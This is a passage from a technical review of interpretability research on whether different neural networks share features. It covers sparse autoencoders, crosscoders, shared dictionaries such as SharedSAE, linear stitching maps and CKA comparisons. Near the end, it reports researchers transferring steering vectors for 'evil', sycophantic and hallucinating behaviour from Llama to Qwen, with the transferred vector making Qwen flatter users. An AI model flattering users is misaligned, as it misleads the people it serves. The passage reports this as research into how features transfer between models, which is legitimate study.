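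The study's abstract refers to pretrained vision and language models, but its limitations section says the evidence covers only artificial vision encoders. Its theory applies to any activations of the form Az, but its experiments do not test whether language models have a large enough gap to matter.

### Separately trained SAEs on image networks

In earlier experiments, Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025), in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, avoided joint training by training each SAE on only one network. They mainly used soft matching, a score that pairs the units of two networks so that their total correlation is as high as possible. When the networks have different numbers of units, a unit can divide its weight among several partners.

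Superposition lowers this score. If a neuron in one network represents a single feature, and a neuron in the other mixes that feature equally with two others, all uncorrelated, the correlation between the neurons is 1/√3, or about 0.58. If one network's neurons combine features 1 and 2, 3 and 4, and so on, while the other's combine 2 and 3, 4 and 5, and so on, each neuron shares only one of its two features with its best match, so their correlation is 0.5 even though both networks represent the same features.

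The team checked that such differences arise in training. They compressed 64 sparse features into 8, 16 or 32 neurons and trained each size from two seeds. The weights show which features each neuron holds, so the team could compare the arrangements without an SAE. Almost every neuron had a best match below 0.5. Replacing the neurons with SAE codes sharply raised the soft-matching score for networks with 16 or 32 neurons but lowered it for those with 8, probably because the 8-neuron networks had kept few of the same features.

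The same test on image classifiers gave mixed results. Longon and colleagues trained two copies of ResNet50, a convolutional network, and two of ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, from different seeds. SAE codes matched better than the original units at both layers of the transformer and at the deep layer of ResNet50, but worse at ResNet50's intermediate layer. The team suggests that this layer has simpler features with little superposition, so the SAE's errors outweigh its benefits.

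Another explanation is possible for the transformer. The units came from the output of its MLP blocks, where the coordinates are largely arbitrary. Two networks that differed only by a rotation would score badly on soft matching even without superposition, and SAEs could correct for the rotation too.

Regression does not have this weakness, since rotating the inputs leaves its predictions unchanged. The team used it to predict one network's original units, and the other network's SAE code generally predicted them better than that other network's original units did. They also tested an untrained SAE of the same size to control for the larger number of inputs. The trained SAE was not fitted to the network being predicted, so this is better evidence than the result for DINO and CLIP. It still does not separate superposition from nonlinearity, because a trained SAE may provide more useful nonlinear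 functions of the activations than a random one. Longon and colleagues acknowledge that the SAE may construct new representations instead of uncovering existing ones.

SAE codes also helped predict brain activity. The team used fMRI recordings from people who looked at thousands of photographs, and focused on the later visual areas. For the person whose results are in the main text, the codes improved predictions by 13.9% for ResNet50 and 3.5% for the transformer. The other three people showed similar patterns.

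However, predicting one SAE's code from another's worked poorly. In the image classifiers, it scored consistently lower than predicting original units from original units, and among the small networks, only the one with 32 neurons improved. Longon and colleagues attribute this to the combined errors of two SAEs and the redundant features in large dictionaries. Features that appear in only one training run are presumably also hard to predict. Of their regressions, this is the most relevant to work that compares the features of two SAEs, and its results go in the opposite direction from those of the simulations.

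### Nearest neighbours in sparse codes

*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* is the only one of these studies to include large language models. Its 24 models are language models, text-embedding models, image models and models trained on images with text. The models trained on both give separate vectors for images and text, so there are 30 representations in all. The language model vectors come from the residual stream at the middle layer, averaged over all tokens of a caption.

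The team used captioned photographs to train a separate TopK SAE with 16,384 features for each representation. They then found each item's ten nearest neighbours in samples of 1,000 items and measured how many neighbours two models had in common. The sparse codes usually shared more neighbours than the original vectors did, especially when one model used text and the other images.

The most striking case is ViT-MAE, an image model trained to fill in missing parts of pictures. Huh and colleagues had found surprisingly little similarity between it and other models. The new experiments confirm this for the original vectors, but most of the gap disappears when the sparse codes are compared instead.

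Nearest neighbours suit this comparison because superposition distorts them less than it distorts a full table of distances. Suppose each input has 32 active features of equal strength, with random directions in 1,024 dimensions. The cosine between two inputs is the share of active features they have in common, plus interference from all the other pairs of directions. The interference has a typical size of 1/√1,024, or 0.03. This hardly affects the cosine of two inputs that share 16 features, which is about 0.5. But sharing two features instead of one raises the cosine by only 0.03, so interference can easily reverse the order of such pairs. Two models will then have the same close neighbours but rank the remaining inputs differently. This would fit the calibrated results of Gröger and colleagues, in which models still shared neighbourhoods but the trend in CKA largely disappeared.

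Some of the gain from sparse codes may come from removing much of what the inputs have in common. The team found that subtracting the average vector from every activation, then scaling the results to length 1, also increased the number of shared neighbours for all pairs of models. Their sparse codes remove shared content too, because they leave out any feature that is active on more than 10% of the inputs. Comparing sparse codes with centred vectors would show how much the SAE adds.

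The exceptions, where sparse codes shared fewer neighbours, mostly involve two models trained on the same kind of data. The evidence for hidden similarity is therefore less consistent for pairs of language models than for a language model and an image model. The authors attribute this to similar models having similar feature directions, which leaves less difference for an SAE to remove. This agrees with the Gram-matrix result that raw activations hide no similarity when two models' features are arranged identically.

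The team also tested whether the features themselves match. They searched for the one-to-one pairing of features between two dictionaries that gave the greatest overlap in activations, then shuffled the items and repeated the search. The real overlap exceeded the shuffled average by thousands of standard deviations. The overlap is therefore not due to chance, but it could still be modest.

Some differences between models may come from sampling error rather than from how their features are arranged. In a comparison of language models with text-embedding models on single English words, similarity was higher for common words than for rare ones. The drop in similarity was roughly proportional to one over the square root of a word's frequency, which is the usual pattern for sampling error. If a model has learned a rare word poorly, an SAE can't recover a cleaner representation of it.

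### Whether there is superposition to undo

All of this assumes that models use superposition, which some researchers now dispute. Cammarata bases much of the case against it on the image model InceptionV1, whose last layer had almost no neurons that people could easily interpret. When the model was retrained with newer architectural features, at the same size and on the same data, 99% to 100% of that layer's neurons were easy to interpret. Cammarata blames the original problem on deep layers that learned badly and on weak interpretability tools.

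On this account, many of the remaining mixed neurons started with one meaning and later added related ones. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later the phrase "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". A list of the texts that activate this neuron would look like an arbitrary mixture. Cammarata presents the essay as a working hypothesis, and its figures depend on what counts as a single meaning.

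Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that promotes the word "John" for two seemingly unrelated inputs, the author of a Gospel and the password-cracking program John the Ripper. They also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers.

These results, like those of Tigges and colleagues and Arora and colleagues, are limited to MLP neurons, whereas most of the SAEs that researchers have compared across language models take the residual stream as input.

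Pythia-160m has 12 layers with 3,072 MLP neurons each, and all 36,864 neurons write into the same 768-dimensional residual stream. If every neuron had its own meaning, the residual stream would have to hold 48 directions per dimension. Many neurons may write similar information, so the number of distinct features could be much smaller. Still, the residual stream can have superposition even if each neuron has a single clear meaning, and such neurons may even make superposition there more likely.

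Linsefors (2026) draws the same distinction in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*. Linsefors expects something like superposition in the residual stream of a model close to full capacity, which has more need for compression, but not in its MLP neurons, because having it in both places would create too much interference. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) argue in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* that features that never interact in practice can still appear strongly connected, because a model has to write and read even a perfect set of features through a residual stream with few dimensions.

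The challenge is relevant to the image results because Longon and colleagues compared individual channels of ResNet50, which are closer to the neurons that Cammarata studied. If those channels each have one meaning, something else must explain the gain at the deep layer.

Low similarity between small and large models may also reflect a real difference in their features. Cammarata trained versions of InceptionV1 that differed in size by a factor of 300. The small ones had coarser concepts rather than unrelated concepts packed together. For example, they had one neuron for many kinds of car, where a larger model had separate neurons for each kind. If language models behave the same way, a small model lacks some of a large model's features, and an SAE could not recover them from the small model's activations.

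Another objection is to the equation y = Az itself. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained one steering vector that produced four different behaviours when added to a model's activations at four strengths. Hewitt also found pairs of vectors that steered the model towards two different tasks when used separately, but towards an unrelated third task when added together. Neither result should occur if a vector's direction stands for one feature and its length for that feature's intensity.

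These vectors came from a search for unusual effects, and they may push the model into states that ordinary text never produces. The theory assumes only that activations on ordinary text are approximately sparse sums of fixed directions. Even so, two models that share a code z might not use it in the same way, because later layers may respond differently to the same direction at different strengths.

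## One dictionary for several models and transfer between models

If two models represent the same features, one dictionary should describe both, and a simple map should convert one model's features into the other's. Several teams have built such dictionaries and maps. Their successes should be interpreted carefully, because training a dictionary on several models at once can itself produce agreement between the models.

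### Crosscoders and the preference for shared features

Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced the crosscoder, an SAE that reads activations from several layers or models and computes a single code from all of them. For models A and B, with activations x and y for the same text, the code is

h = ReLU(xE₁ + yE₂ + b)

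and each model has its own decoder, D₁ or D₂. A feature therefore has one activation but two decoder vectors. If its vector is long in A and close to zero in B, the feature belongs to A only. On the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and the base model behind it, a crosscoder with a million features found between four and five thousand specific to each model. The two decoder vectors of the remaining features nearly always pointed the same way.

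The size of the shared group is not a reliable measure of how much the models have in common, because the loss favours shared features. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues explain why in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*. Suppose a feature lowers the reconstruction loss by 5 and adds a sparsity penalty of 1 in each model that uses it. A feature shared by two models then improves the total by 8, and an exclusive one by 4. If the dictionary is too small for every feature, training selects shared features over exclusive ones. In artificial data with 700 true features and a dictionary of 1,024 entries, the exclusive features that the dictionary did learn fired more often than the shared ones. The difference disappeared with 450 true features and 4,096 entries. The team concludes that, when space is short, an exclusive feature has to cover several things at once to be included.

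Jiralerspong and Bricken also found, in artificial data, that crosscoders learn features exclusive to one model later than shared ones. To counter this, they reserve part of the dictionary for each model. With 5% of the features reserved, a crosscoder for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B found a Qwen feature for agreement with Chinese Communist Party narratives and a Llama feature for American exceptionalism. A standard crosscoder found only a broad version of the Qwen feature. In the artificial data, however, shared features took some of the reserved places. The number of exclusive features that a joint dictionary finds therefore depends partly on its design.

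### A universal dictionary for image models

A crosscoder needs every model's activations to compute its code. In *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025) gave each model its own encoder, so that the code can be computed from one model's activations. They used three image models: DinoV2, trained on images alone; SigLIP, trained on images with captions; and a vision transformer (ViT) trained to classify photographs. Each training step picks one model at random, encodes its activations and reconstructs all three models' activations from that code. The dictionary has 6,144 features.

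A code from one model explained some of the variance in each of the others, and over 1,000 features fired about equally often in all three. But on average, only 27% to 34% of a feature's firings in one model were on the same part of an image as firings in both of the others. The features that fired together most often also contributed most to the reconstruction, which Thasarathan and colleagues take as a sign that important features are universal. Some of this correlation is expected anyway, because a feature that fires often will tend to score high on both measures.

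The team then trained an ordinary SAE on each model and matched its decoder vectors one-to-one with those of the universal dictionary. At a cosine threshold of 0.5, 38% of features had a match for ViT, 26% for DinoV2 and 23% for SigLIP, compared with none for random vectors. Thasarathan and colleagues infer that joint training finds features that may not emerge in separate training. However, Paulo and Belrose found that separate SAEs also disagree when only the seed differs. Determining how much of the mismatch comes from joint training would require a second separate SAE on each image model.

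### SharedSAE

Ognev and colleagues trained SharedSAE, a joint dictionary, on activations from Qwen3, Llama-3.2, OLMo-2 and Gemma-3, taken at about 85% of each model's depth. It has 32,768 features, of which 128 are active per token. The models share the list of features but no weights, so feature 500, for example, has a separate encoder vector and decoder vector in each model. The whole system is as large as four ordinary SAEs, but it reduces the work of interpretation because people have one list of features to label instead of four.

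For each piece of text, every model's encoder computes a value for every feature. The method scales each model's vector of values to length 1, adds the four vectors and picks the 128 features with the highest totals. Each model keeps its own values for those features. Its decoder reconstructs its activations from these values and, after adjusting for size, from each of the other models' values. The loss is the sum of all these reconstruction errors. In half of the training steps, the method picks the 128 features using only one randomly chosen model's values, which prepares the dictionary for use with a single model.

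The scaling matters because typical activation sizes differ by a factor of about a thousand between the models. Without it, Gemma accounted for 93% of the vote.

The team matched tokens by their text, ignoring differences in case and spacing. In 93% of matches, the matched text was a single token in every model. This matching kept 91% to 93% of each model's tokens and failed mainly on scripts such as Khmer and on very long strings of digits. Training used 3.9 million matched positions, all from English educational web pages.

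SharedSAE explains 80.3% of the variance on average when it selects features using one model alone, compared with 83.1% for separate SAEs and 76.0% for a universal SAE that the team trained on the same data. Putting the reconstructions back into the models gives almost the same prediction loss for SharedSAE as for separate SAEs, but SharedSAE changes the predicted probabilities more, with an average KL divergence from the originals of 0.33 compared with 0.27.

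The four models share more of the dictionary across a large sample than on a single token. In a sample of 100,000 tokens, about 13,600 features were active on at least 0.1% of tokens in at least one model. Of these, 79% reached that threshold in all four models and 8% in only one. On a single token, 59 of the 128 features selected separately for each model are common to all four, compared with about 3 by chance. Those 59 features alone explain 72.5% of the variance, nearly as much as the 74.6% explained by a model's own 59 strongest features.

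### Agreement that joint training creates

Because of basis ambiguity, SAEs trained separately on two models can divide the same plane into different directions and so miss a real similarity. Joint training makes the dictionaries divide the plane in the same way, but the models already shared the plane before that training.

Joint training can also produce a shared feature that one of the models does not use. Suppose one model has separate features for December, January and February, and another has a single feature for winter months. The first model's encoder can sum the three month features and activate on any of them. The dictionary will then include "winter month" as a feature of both models, although the first model never groups these months. The loss favors this because the combined feature helps reconstruct the second model's activations.

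The correlations between features roughly indicate the strength of the effect. Each feature in separate SAEs is paired with the one it correlates with most, whereas SharedSAE's dictionary already defines the pairs.

| Comparison | Median correlation |
|---|---|
| Separate SAEs on different models | 0.45 |
| Two SAEs on Qwen3 from different seeds | 0.77 |
| SharedSAE, each model choosing features alone | 0.79 |
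| SharedSAE, all models choosing together | 0.90 |

SharedSAE's features agree across four different models as well as the features of two separate SAEs agree on a single model. A score that high cannot measure only how similar the models are.

In the first two rows, retraining the SAE lowers the score by 0.23, and changing the model lowers it by a further 0.32. In Wang and colleagues' comparison of Pythia and Mamba, by contrast, the SAEs accounted for most of the mismatch. The two studies used different models and searched for matching features differently, and the Qwen3 figure comes from a single pair of SAEs.

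The last two rows of the table show one of several controls that Ognev and colleagues ran. When active features are selected jointly for all the models, the same features are active in each by construction, which raises the correlation. For SPARC, an earlier shared dictionary that the team retrained on the same data, the median correlation was 0.94 with joint selection and 0 with separate selection for each model. The zero overstates the failure, because Gemma used only about a quarter of SPARC's dictionary. Features in that quarter correlated well between Gemma and the other models, but the far more numerous features outside it hardly correlated at all.

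Another control removed the part of the loss that rewards reconstructing one model from another's code. In these smaller training runs, each model's own reconstruction stayed as good as before, but the median correlation fell from 0.87 to 0.70, and the variance that one model's code explained in another fell from 60% to 4%. Dictionaries that agree much less can therefore reconstruct each model's own activations equally well, and the loss selects the ones that agree. Even the 0.70 partly reflects pressure from training, because features were still selected jointly across models in half of the steps.

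Shuffling the features between models reduced the correlation to about zero. This rules out chance, but a feature that training forced on a model would give the same result. The median correlation of 0.72 on Wikipedia text, which the dictionary had never processed, also has a limited meaning: it shows only that the agreement extends beyond the training pages.

Freezing the dictionary gives better evidence because a new model can't influence which features are in it. The team trained SharedSAE on three of the models, froze it, and then trained only an encoder and a decoder for the fourth. Across the four choices of held-out model, the frozen dictionary explained 98% as much variance as the held-out model's own SAE, with the same median correlation of 0.785 as before. It also worked for Qwen3.5-2B, which uses linear attention instead of standard attention in most of its layers. The features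 of the first three models are therefore easy to read from the activations of a new one. But the new model may not use these features itself, since its encoder could have learned to assemble them, as with the winter months.

Comparing the decoder vectors is a test that training does not directly influence, because nothing in the loss rewards similar angles in different models. On the features that all four models use, SVCCA between the models' decoder vectors was 0.34, compared with 0.17 for shuffled pairs, and RSA was 0.31, compared with 0.00. Ognev and colleagues consider this weaker than their other evidence, but it is the most relevant result for the hypothesis that feature spaces have the same geometry, and obtaining it did not require a search for matching pairs. An RSA of 0.31 is still low, though higher than the 0.25 that Lan and colleagues found between a Gemma model and its instruct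 version.

A stricter control would be to train the same dictionary on transformers with random weights. The dictionary might well align their single-token features, and any agreement between these models would come from the text.

### Carrying features through a linear map

An alternative to joint training is to fit a map between two models' activations and send existing features through it. Chen, Merullo and colleagues did this in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) for pairs of models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Gemma 2 families. For each pair, they fitted two affine maps (a matrix multiplication plus a constant), one from the small model to the large one and one back. They trained each map to reproduce the other model's activations, with a penalty to keep the two maps close to inverses of each other.

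The team tested each map by using it to join the first part of one model to the last part of the other. The table gives the next-token loss, where lower is better.

| Pair | Small model | Large model | Small, then large | Large, then small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70m and 160m | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 4.21 |
| GPT-2 small and medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 3.35 |
| Gemma 2 2B and 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.73 |

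Chen and colleagues describe the predictions as close to the originals. This is fair for GPT-2 small followed by GPT-2 medium, which does only slightly worse than the small model alone. But every combination does worse than either of its models alone. Going from the small Gemma model to the large one raises the large model's loss by 0.92, which lowers the geometric mean probability it gives to the correct token by a factor of about 2.5. A map can reproduce most of the variance and still lose directions that matter for prediction.

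The same maps turn an SAE for the small model into one for the large model. If P is the matrix of the map down and Q is the matrix of the map up, the large model's activation passes through P, the SAE's encoder E and decoder D, and then Q. Ignoring constants, this is equivalent to an SAE on the large model with encoder PE and decoder DQ. Its decoder vectors all lie in the image of Q. For the Pythia models, this means that 32,768 decoder vectors in a 768-dimensional space would lie in a subspace of at most 512 dimensions.

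Without further training, the transferred SAEs were poor, leaving up to 42% of the variance unexplained in Gemma. They were more useful as a starting point for training. On Pythia-160m, an SAE initialized with the transferred weights reached about 90% explained variance with 30% to 50% less computation than one initialized randomly. This comparison counts the computation used to fit the map but not to train the first SAE. Part of the gain may come from starting with directions in which the activations vary a lot, so random directions sent through the same map would be a fairer baseline than random weights.

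Single vectors transferred better than whole SAEs. The team trained linear classifiers on Pythia-70m for eight yes-or-no tasks, then applied them to Pythia-160m's activations after mapping those activations into the smaller model's space. On average, the transferred classifiers were about as accurate as classifiers trained on Pythia-160m itself.

Steering vectors transferred between models with mixed results. Lan and colleagues had suggested that such transfer might be possible but did not test it. Chen and colleagues computed vectors that make one Gemma model answer in another language, mapped them to the other Gemma model and tested them on 163 prompts. Depending on the language, the mapped vector ranged from working about as well as the model's own to hardly working at all, and it tended to work better for more frequent languages. Vectors for following formatting instructions transferred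 less well.

These results support Lan and colleagues' suggestion within a model family, but they don't necessarily show that the models' feature spaces have similar geometry. An affine map can change the angles between features, so a vector could transfer even where RSA is low. All the pairs also share training data and a tokenizer.

In GPT-2, features that respond to sentence structure, such as the last comma in a list, transferred fairly consistently, while features that depend on meaning tended to transfer either very well or very badly. One feature in GPT-2 small makes a later part of the model attend less to earlier tokens. After transfer to GPT-2 medium, it still did this for one attention head but increased attention in another.

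Jiralerspong and Bricken used a crosscoder instead of a fitted map to transfer steering vectors between model families. They started with Llama vectors for "evil", "sycophantic" and "hallucinating" behaviour, and for each one found the shared features whose Llama decoder vectors were closest to it in direction. They then took a weighted average of those features' Qwen decoder vectors to get a steering vector for Qwen. None of the original vectors was close to a single feature, with cosine similarities of at most 0.38. The new sycophancy vector made Qwen flatter users much as the original did in Llama. The comparison rests mainly on sample responses, so it is hard to say how reliable the method is.

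They also checked the features their crosscoder had assigned to one model, using a separately fitted linear map. They steered one model with each feature and the other with its mapped version, and Claude Opus 4.1 rated how similar the effects were. Many features from the reserved part of the dictionary got the lowest possible rating. Some differences between Llama and Qwen therefore show up outside the crosscoder too, even though almost all the features in the dictionary of Ognev and colleagues are shared.

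### Similar representations and different behaviour

Two models can have the same features and still act differently. If both have a feature for insults, it may lead one model to refuse a request and the other to continue in the same tone. Linear CKA between the two models at that feature's layer could still be 1.

Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, looked for this gap in 14 language models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, plus two with about 70 billion. They recorded the models' activations on 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and truthfulness. CKA between models was higher on problems that most models failed (0.897) than on problems that most solved (0.830), although the reverse held for mathematics. CKA was also higher on problems where the two models gave different answers (0.951) than where they gave the same answer (0.906), and higher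 for untrained models (0.864) than for trained ones (0.612).

Usama and Chang's version of CKA has no correction for small samples. By Murphy and colleagues' approximation, two random matrices with 3,000 columns would score 0.79 with 800 rows and 0.94 with 201, the number of problems in the hardest group. The figures for real activations would be lower, but differences of a few hundredths are still hard to interpret. The result for untrained models is more reliable, because a score based on shared neighbours gave the same order (0.59 against 0.44). Usama and Chang conclude that training makes models less similar, but similarity that comes from the text of the problems would explain the untrained models' high score equally well.

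The study's largest effect is a drop in CKA from 0.875 in the layers before a "decision" to 0.274 in the layers after it. The dividing line is the first layer at which a linear classifier can predict, better than chance, whether the model will answer correctly. Deep layers score 0.917 in another of the paper's analyses, so the drop must depend a good deal on how the study divides or pairs the layers. It is therefore weak evidence for a sharp boundary between shared input processing and separate reasoning.

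The causal test has a similar weakness. A classifier that predicts one model's correctness from its activations was 66% accurate on other models, while always guessing the more common outcome would be 62.9% accurate. Removing the directions the classifier used changed 1.5% of answers on the five problems that all 14 models had solved, and 5.5% on a larger set of 224. Usama and Chang infer that models share information about correctness without using it. But removing directions that barely predict correctness should change few answers anyway, so the test provides little evidence about stronger features.

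SharedSAE allows a more direct test, because one can activate the same feature in each model and compare the effects. Ognev and colleagues first had 90 features labeled separately for each model, based on the examples that activated them most strongly. For 88 of the features, the labels for all four models named the same concept. The researchers then added each of 280 features to the models' activations and listed the 30 tokens whose probability rose most. For the same feature, two models typically shared about a fifth of these tokens, while mismatched features shared none. The overlap in meaning is probably larger, because comparing tokens misses translations. For example, the feature for rock layers promoted English words in Gemma and their Chinese equivalents in Qwen.

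Steering with 12 of the features shifted all four models towards the intended concept, while steering with random features at the same strength had almost no effect. Features for broad topics worked best. Features for month names and citation years did not change what any model wrote about at any strength, even though features for single tokens usually have the closest matches between models.
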